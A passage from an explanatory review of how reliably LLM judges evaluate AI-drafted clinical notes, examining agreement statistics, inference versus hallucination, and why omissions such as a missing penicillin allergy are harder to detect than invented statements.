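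Second, the ICC of 0.818 describes the reliability of the two sets of scores averaged together, which is higher than the reliability of either set alone. The standard conversion to a single set, ICC / (2 − ICC), gives 0.818 / 1.182, or 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, another reported measure of agreement, is similar at 0.677.

Third, the calculation apparently pools the attributes, because the confidence interval is about as narrow as one would expect from 320 pairs of scores (eight attributes for each of 40 summaries). If most summaries are easy to understand but poorly synthesized, a judge can agree with physicians partly by scoring comprehensibility high and synthesis low, regardless of a summary's content.

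Pooling also hides rare errors. Suppose 4 of the 40 summaries contain a dangerous mistake, such as 50 mg of lisinopril instead of 5 mg, and physicians score each of them 2 for accuracy. A judge gives all four a 5 but matches the physicians on every other score. If the physicians' 320 scores have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the ICC is 0.97, although the judge missed all four mistakes. A high ICC is good evidence that a judge can compare summarization systems on overall quality, but almost no evidence of how often it catches serious errors. Measuring that requires a test with known errors.

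LLM judges agree less with clinicians in studies that look at one criterion at a time. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating judges separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared six open models with panels of radiologists on 180 summaries of Russian patient records. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. For two sets of scores, the equivalent Spearman correlation is 2*W* − 1, so unrelated rankings give a *W* of 0.5. The best judges averaged a *W* of 0.66 over five criteria, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.32. The models' scores also depended on the rating scale. One judge gave the same summary 3 out of 4,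 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10 for completeness, naming the same faults each time.

### Inference or invention

A judge's accuracy score also depends on what the judge counts as an error. Doctors translate what patients tell them into medical terms and draw conclusions from it, and a good draft note includes those terms and conclusions.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the research group at Augnito argues that judges often mistake paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences for hallucinations. Augnito sells AI software for clinical documentation, so it benefits from a definition of hallucination that makes such software look more accurate. The group had an LLM write notes from 100 consultations in the standard SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment and plan), then checked the notes' claims with two judges. The first was instructed to reject anything that nobody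 had directly stated. The second accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up terms in medical databases. The first judge labelled 35.2% of claims as hallucinations and the second 9.1%, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

Some of the first judge's rejections were plainly wrong. In one consultation, a patient said he took Zestril for his blood pressure. The judge rejected the statement that he took lisinopril, although Zestril is a brand of lisinopril. It also rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had used the word "vomiting" instead of "emesis". Few definitions of faithfulness are this literal. The definition from Maynez and colleagues, for example, allows paraphrase and inference.

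Diagnoses are harder to judge. The same note recorded peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named. But the patient had taken ibuprofen daily for six months, and the doctor stopped it and ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. A doctor reading the transcript would probably reach the same diagnosis, and the second judge accepted it.

Strict checks can reject doctors' own writing too. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFact, which checks hospital summaries claim by claim against the patient's record. It often labelled clinicians' statements as unsupported because the clinicians had mentioned things that were not in the record. Agreement among clinicians themselves ranged from 66.6% on sentences from human-written summaries to 88.5% on single claims from LLM-written ones.

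The opposing argument is that a note records what happened in a particular consultation, so a reasonable guess can make the record false. Augnito's second judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" (referral to a stomach specialist). The doctor never mentioned a referral, but guidelines recommend one. A colleague reading the note would believe the doctor had considered it. In the lisinopril case, the second judge would still reject 50 mg, because its rules require a basis for every specific dose. But it could accept "cough probably due to lisinopril", which is plausible but unfaithful.

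Augnito's evidence that the second judge is right is also weak. The paper compares only average rates. If annotators reject 10 claims in 100 and a judge rejects 9 different ones, the averages nearly match even though the two agree on no errors. The second judge also differed from the first in several ways, so the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% does not show how much came from accepting synonyms, which nobody disputes, and how much from accepting inferences.

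The paper's sample note contains an invention that could easily pass as an inference. It records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. The patient said that he had smoked for about 15 years but did not say how much. The table comparing the two judges on this consultation does not include this claim. It lists two inventions that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the printed note.

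A judge could combine the two policies by accepting synonyms, rejecting unsupported details, and listing inferences separately for the doctor to confirm. Only the doctor knows whether "probably due to lisinopril" was part of the assessment.

### Claim checks in the Beyond Transcription challenge

The 2026 Beyond Transcription challenge used a claim check on a larger scale. Teams built systems that write SOAP notes from recordings without an intermediate transcript. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the systems that won both tracks.

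The organisers ranked the systems by how well the medical terms in their notes matched those in reference notes written by an LLM-based system, using F1. They also split each submitted note into claims and had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, check every claim against the correct transcript. Among the leading systems, 0.08% to 0.41% of claims were hallucinated and 0.10% to 0.55% contradicted the transcript. At 30 claims per note, that would mean one hallucinated claim in about 42 notes for the best of these systems and one in about 8 for the worst.

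Even the lenient judge in Augnito's study found a rate more than 20 times higher. The challenge notes may have been better, since the systems had trained on thousands of similar conversations, all synthetic. But Gemma may also have missed errors, and the results include no clinicians' ratings that could show whether it did.

Across 21 submissions, the ranking measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the judge's faithfulness scores and −0.93 with its hallucination rates. This was reassuring for the winning team, which had trained its systems to maximise the ranking measure. Such training can teach a system to pad its notes with likely medical terms, but the judge's results showed no sign of that.

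Olev and Alumäe point out that both signals ultimately come from LLMs, so the correlation could partly reflect shared preferences, and that the agreement may be weaker for single notes. Matching terms is also a poor way to find a wrong dose, because a note that mentions lisinopril will probably get credit for the drug whether the dose is 5 mg or 50 mg.

### How often clinicians have checked the judges

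Developers already cite LLM judges' verdicts as evidence of quality. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), of the telehealth company Included Health, report that an LLM judge found their scribe's notes on mock visits better than experts' notes. More than 540 of the company's clinicians have used the scribe.

Such a result depends on the judge's accuracy, and few studies provide comparable evidence of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026, of which 21 concerned clinical documentation. It compiled rates of agreement with experts from 13 studies, Cohen's kappa from 10 and correlations from 13. Together these are at most 36 of the 134 studies (27%), though others measured agreement in different ways.

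The median agreement rate was 83% and the median kappa was 0.78, but both depend on how researchers define agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. In another, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because most texts received the same rating.

More recent results on notes are similar. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians scored 150 notes from patient intake, and their scores correlated with an LLM judge's at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. Three models wrote the notes, so some of this agreement may come from differences between the models. *EvalSense* (2026), which presents an evaluation tool from NHS England, compared several evaluation methods on notes from doctor-patient conversations and found that the methods' scores differed considerably in quality. A hospital should therefore test the exact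 judge and prompt it plans to use against its own clinicians' ratings.

### Checklists from clinicians' feedback

Instead of asking for a score from 1 to 5, a rubric can consist of yes/no questions. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, built one from comments and star ratings that doctors had left on about 22,000 notes. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, the company whose scribe wrote them. The checklist covers the part of the note that gives the assessment and plan:

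1. An LLM reads the comments in batches and proposes questions to which a good note would get the answer "yes".
2. It merges questions that ask nearly the same thing, and drops any that don't apply to every visit.
3. For each question, an LLM rewrites ten good notes so that they should fail. The question survives only if the judge answers "no" for at least 70% of them.
4. A program chooses a small set of questions that covers as many comments as possible.

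The third step is useful because it tests the judge against known failures on each question. But it measures only whether the judge detects those failures, so a judge that answered "no" too often would also pass.

Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting 25-question checklist with a 10-question one that an LLM had written without seeing any feedback. When they damaged good notes by deleting, shuffling or repeating text or adding irrelevant sentences, scores on the 25-question checklist fell about two and a half times as much as scores on the other. On 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher on average with the 25-question checklist but not with the 10-question one. This average difference does not show how often the checklist would pick the note the experts preferred.

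Relying on feedback also limits what a checklist can cover, since doctors comment only on problems they notice. If a doctor signs a note without noticing that a dose is wrong, the feedback won't include that error. Most of the sample questions that Zhou and colleagues print check whether the note includes something, such as a follow-up plan or the reasons for a change in medication, so a note with the wrong dose could pass all of them.

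Although these checklists consist of questions, they are closer to direct rating than to a question-based check, because the judge assesses the note against fixed criteria and does not compare answers from two texts. The questions must also suit every visit, so they cannot cover details such as a particular patient's lisinopril dose or allergies. A question-based check can cover these details because new questions are written for each consultation.

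## Clinical notes: finding what was left out

Draper and colleagues found that omissions are the most common errors in AI-drafted notes. This matches three published audits cited by Fox and colleagues, in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Fox and colleagues also ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. A panel of models confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes and at least one omission in 87 of them (15%). The largest group of failures was missing or wrongly recorded information about allergies and medication. Such rates depend on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues varied the instructions to the reviewing models, the models reported problems in anywhere from 27.8% to 96.5% of notes.

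### Why gaps are hard to detect

An LLM judge can compare "50 mg" in a note with "5 mg" in the transcript. But if the note leaves out a penicillin allergy that the transcript mentions, there is no statement about the allergy in the note for the judge to compare.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this difficulty outside medicine. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 LLMs both versions, and asked for the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, reached an average F1 of 69.6% with reasoning. Three of the models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted into the poems and code. They scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code, about 57 points higher on average than for removed lines.

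The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which an LLM draws on earlier text, finds relevant passages using a "key" computed for each token, and a missing line has no key. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also marks where to look. Placeholders don't help with checking a clinical note, because anyone who could place them correctly would already have found the omissions.

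### Listing the facts first

A judge can look for something specific if a model first lists the facts that the note might contain. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, introduced an early method of this kind and knew of no previous studies on measuring omissions. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation between a doctor and a patient.
2. It checks whether the summary includes each fact. A fact counts as omitted if any part is missing, such as "severe" in "severe pain".
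3. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses and grades each fact's importance to them as critical (1), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
4. It groups facts that point to the same underlying process, such as inflammation. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*, so the only evidence for something gets 1.
5. A program adds up the omitted facts, using the higher of the two scores for each:

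score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness)

In one example, a summary about a patient with fatigue left out her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three minor facts (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8. One of the minor facts was a trip to Vermont, which would matter if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

Schumacher and colleagues report that three doctors reviewed 330 facts and broadly agreed with the method. But the weights measure only how much a fact affects the diagnosis. A penicillin allergy doesn't help explain a cough, so it might get a weight of just 0.1, even though leaving it out could be more dangerous than leaving out anything else in the lisinopril note.

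### Why doctors' notes could not serve as the answer key

To measure how often a judge detects omissions, researchers need notes with known gaps. A clinician's note on the same consultation is an imperfect reference for checking an AI-drafted one, because clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and the average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Other notes gave a definite diagnosis where the doctor had been unsure, as in "i think you've got a little contusion".

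A single strict model made these judgements, and the notes in one collection are terse by design, so the averages may be too high. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, describe the same problem in rehabilitation. The therapists' notes in their data contain about one word for every thirteen spoken. Such notes can also record things nobody said aloud.

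Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further model checks review the list.
2. A model uses the list to correct the clinician's note. The result is the clean note.
3. Another step finds every place where the clean note states each fact.
4. The researchers' software then removes one fact, or adds or alters one, to make a faulty twin.
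5. Models from two companies check that nothing else has changed.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves, each with its own list of facts. The model found 646 of the 650 listed facts.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because the clean notes stated 32% of facts in more than one place. The checking models rejected 44% of attempts, usually because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore includes complete omissions, omissions where a fragment of the fact remains elsewhere in the note, and omissions where the full fact is restated elsewhere. For example, a note might lose the line "Allergies: penicillin" but still say "avoid amoxicillin, penicillin allergy" in the plan.

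The benchmark contains 500 pairs of notes, of which 495 were used for evaluation. Of these, 293 have an omission and 202 have a commission error. The pairs share 112 clean notes.

### Eight ways to rate a whole note

Fox and colleagues first tested eight simple judges, all using GPT-5.4. The judges differed in whether the prompt asked about faithfulness alone or also about completeness, whether the answer was a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the model answered once or eight times. The table gives paired discrimination for both kinds of error, then the share of notes flagged.

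| Criterion | Answer | Times asked | Commission errors | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
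| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges detected commission errors well, with paired discrimination between 0.79 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. For omissions, the range was 0.50 to 0.63. Even the best design flagged notes with omissions barely more often than clean ones. The two designs that caught about 40% of omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean notes.

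The commission pairs came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they might have been easier. But when Fox and colleagues kept only the newly built omission pairs, the gap for the best design widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. That design also scored 0.827 on MEDEC, a separate collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. MEDEC contains no omissions, so it supports only the result for commission errors.

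Doctors may not have the same weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and did about equally well on omissions and false statements. But that task was different, and Fox and colleagues did not test doctors on their own notes.

### Changing the request

Each design choice in the table helped only a little. Adding completeness to the criterion and asking for a score instead of a verdict each raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average, and asking eight times raised it by 0.04. Judges asked about completeness flagged more notes of both kinds, while judges that gave scores flagged fewer of both.

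The prompt's wording mattered in one case, Fox and colleagues' own commercial faithfulness judge, which is instructed that omissions are not errors. Detection of omissions fell from 16.4% to 13.1% when that instruction was deleted. Telling the model to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings.

They also used GEPA, a program that has one model read a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt. In the main trial, one new prompt raised paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the consultations used to select the prompt, but lowered it by 2.3 points on those held out for the final test. Neither difference was statistically significant. Without the held-out consultations, the researchers might have adopted a longer prompt with no demonstrated benefit.

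### Checking each fact against the note

The method that worked better resembles *MED-OMIT*, but its aim is to flag single notes:

1. Claude Opus 5 lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. GPT-5.5 removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
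4. GPT-5.5 looks again for any fact marked absent, and must quote the note to overturn that verdict.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For the lisinopril note, the list would include "She is allergic to penicillin", graded critical. The model would not find this in the note, so the program would flag the note and name the allergy as the reason.

The last step greatly affects how many omissions the program catches. If the program instead averages the verdicts, clean notes score 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller test set, with the same verdicts and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

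A judge can follow the same procedure from a single prompt. In an early trial, GEPA produced a prompt with an instruction that none of the starting prompts contained, which was to identify the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for them. The new prompt did poorly at first, when GPT-5.4 was running without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues could treat any lower score as a flag. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight simple judges.

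| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms | Paired discrimination, commission errors | Cost per note | What a flag provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-note rating, asked 8 times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.939 | $0.036 | A score |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.661 | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single call with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.978 | $0.046 per call | A score |

The single call detected significantly more omissions than the pipeline, but its flag doesn't identify the missing fact. Its 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs, which together would cost about $0.14, roughly a third of the pipeline's price. Single runs detected 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions, with false-alarm rates from 6.2% to 9.8%.

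The pipeline is weak at detecting commission errors because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note. A clinic that used it would need a separate faithfulness check.

### Which part of the method helps

Fox and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up the judgement. G-Eval, which scores a note on general criteria, had a paired discrimination of 0.568 on omissions. A judge that wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation reached 0.647. A simple method that listed about 62 facts and scored the note by the share it included reached 0.817. Listing specific facts helped, but dividing the judgement into abstract criteria didn't. The 62-fact method still needed a better flagging rule, because its own required every fact to be present and so flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

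A list of facts helps a judge more when it gives a separate verdict on each fact than when it gives only one score. On the smaller test set, giving the pipeline's list to a plain whole-note judge raised its paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately but didn't grade severity, reached 0.786. The list seems to account for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

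### What the flags would mean in practice

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, of which 300 have an omission. At the rates above, the three methods would give these results:

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-note rating | 25 | 46 | 35% | 275 |
| Pipeline | 74 | 19 | 80% | 226 |
| Single call with reasoning | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 |

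Flagging notes at random would be right 30% of the time, so the whole-note rating is of little use here. Flags from the other two methods are worth a doctor's time, but these methods still miss most of the omissions, so doctors can't assume an unflagged note is complete.

The estimate that 80% of the pipeline's flags are right is also uncertain, because its false-alarm rate comes from 3 flags on 112 clean notes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 7.6%, and at 7.6% only 58% of the flags would be right.

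### Giving the judge time to reason

The eight simple judges ran without reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these limits to match the cost and speed that developers usually want, but the limits also put whole-note rating at a disadvantage. The next table shows how allowing GPT-5.4 to reason affected paired discrimination on omissions, using 131 pairs from the smaller test set.

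| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score for faithfulness and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the pipeline's list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Detailed hand-written prompt about omissions | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt written by GEPA | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Simpler pipeline, a verdict on each fact | 0.786 | – |

Reasoning closed almost half of the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline. It also improved detection of commission errors, so omissions remained harder to detect.

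These results weaken the case for the GEPA prompt. With reasoning, the plain prompt did just as well on paired discrimination, although it didn't tell the model to list any facts. The GEPA prompt's advantage was that clean notes nearly always scored 10, which made it easy to set a threshold. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the plain prompt would allow the same rule.

### A different model as the judge

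Fox and colleagues also ran two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Omissions were again much harder to detect than commission errors, but the plain score for faithfulness and completeness did far better than with GPT-5.4. Asked once, Gemini flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. On the smaller test set, the pipeline with Gemini as its checker detected 22.1%, only 5.6 points more than Gemini's plain rating (16.5%). Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

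If any score below 10 counts as a flag, Gemini's plain rating detects 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. This meets Fox and colleagues' standard for usable detection, which allows up to 10% false alarms. They discount the result because the threshold may not work on other notes, but their single-call method uses the same threshold, so the same objection applies to it.

The failure of whole-note rating seems to be partly a limitation of GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Reasoning can't be switched off in Gemini, so the comparison can't show how much of Gemini's advantage came from the model and how much from a small amount of reasoning.

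### Whether the benchmark favours the pipeline

The pipeline lists facts from a transcript, as the researchers did when they built the benchmark, and both used the same Claude model. The pipeline might therefore do well because it tends to list the same facts that the researchers chose to remove.

Fox and colleagues reply that the 62-fact method did about as well as the simpler pipeline on the same pairs (0.801 against 0.786), although it used different prompts and GPT-5.4 to list the facts. This shows the result doesn't depend on one model or prompt. But that method also starts from a list of transcript facts, so it would also benefit if the benchmark favors such lists.

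They also asked a physician to judge ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed. The physician, who did not know which method had given which verdict, agreed with the pipeline on all ten. One of these notes omitted the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the whole-note judge had passed the note. However, the physician is an author of the study, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

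The authors sell evaluation software and designed the pipeline themselves. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts on it, so others can check most of the work. They withheld the text of the commercial scribes' notes because the products have different terms on republishing it.

### Real notes

The clearest test outside the benchmark used 261 of the notes from the three commercial scribes. The panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174. With their thresholds unchanged, all three methods flagged more notes, both those with omissions and those without errors.

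| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-note rating, asked 8 times | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds did not transfer, apparently because real notes leave out more than the benchmark's clean notes do. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts per real note and 1.1 per benchmark note. Some flags in the last column may also be correct, since the panel could have missed omissions.

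The single call detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, after Fox and colleagues lowered its threshold. They chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may do less well on new ones. They did not adjust the pipeline's rule, so the pipeline has no demonstrated setting that keeps false alarms below 10% on real notes.

Whole-note rating did better here than on the benchmark and met the standard for usable detection, but its low scores may reflect errors other than omissions. The 87 notes contained 284 confirmed errors of all kinds, and a score doesn't show which of them lowered it. The pipeline names a specific fact, and in 34 of the 45 notes it flagged correctly, a rough word-matching test linked that fact to the omission the panel had confirmed. This is good evidence that the pipeline finds real omissions, and the benchmark could not have provided it.

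### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when a fact missing from one place in the note still appeared elsewhere in it. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single call flagged 4, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate alone.

These verdicts may often be reasonable, because a doctor who reads the whole note will still learn of the penicillin allergy if the plan mentions it. A doctor who checks only the allergy section will miss it. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the one removed. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. A clinic would also have to decide which facts each section must contain.

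### An independent test on chatbot answers

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness in judges of medical chatbots. They asked three LLMs whether answers to patients' questions left out important information, and compared the verdicts with standards based on clinicians' annotations. The judges used a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist. Excluding one comparison in which the judges and the standard shared criteria, the area under the curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

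Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more answers, both complete and incomplete, much as a wider criterion did for Fox and colleagues. One exception was Llama 3.3, whose area under the curve rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with one prompt. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time.

This supports the finding that LLMs are poor at judging completeness, but not the claim that omissions are harder to judge than errors of commission, which DeLucia and colleagues did not test. It also shows a limit of checklists. On one of the two datasets, the models had to write the checklists themselves, and their verdicts were no better than chance. Without a transcript, they had to decide from general medical knowledge what a good answer should include. Someone checking a clinical note can instead take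 the list from the consultation.

### Presence checks and source-derived questions

Like a source-derived question, a presence check is written from the source alone and can reveal omissions. To answer a question such as "What is she allergic to?", the model must find an answer in the note, and a program or another model then compares it with the answer from the consultation. In a presence check, the model is given the whole fact, "She is allergic to penicillin", and only has to decide whether the note contains it.

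A presence check needs no separate step to match answers such as "two weeks" and "a fortnight". It is also stricter than the coverage score in LongSumEval, which gives the lisinopril note credit for stating any dose. The same note should fail a presence check for "She takes 5 mg daily". However, a presence check shows only that the correct dose is absent, while comparing the answers to an open question shows both the correct dose and the one in the note.

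A presence check is in effect a claim check with the two texts swapped. A model splits the source into statements and looks for each one in the output. The choice of which text to split matters a lot. In Zhang's earlier tests, splitting the reference exposed far more incomplete answers than splitting the answer did.

This works only if the items on the list are full statements. Hossain and colleagues use a looser check to repair notes. A model lists the medical concepts in the transcript, a program finds those missing from the draft, and a model adds them with support from the transcript. This raised the notes' coverage of the clinicians' documented claims by up to 7.08 percentage points. But the program checks only for concepts, so a draft that mentions lisinopril passes even if it gives the wrong dose.

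Presence checks, like source-derived questions, cannot find pure additions. On ten pairs in which the faulty note contained an invented fact, the full pipeline's paired discrimination was 0.30, meaning it usually scored the faulty note higher. Ten pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but there is no reason to expect better from a score that rewards a note for covering more facts.

Fox and colleagues did not compare open questions derived from the source with presence checks. Their 25-item checklist comes closest to open questions, and it did worse than the 62-fact list, but the two differed in length as well as form. It is therefore unclear whether open questions would detect as many omissions as presence checks if both covered the same facts.
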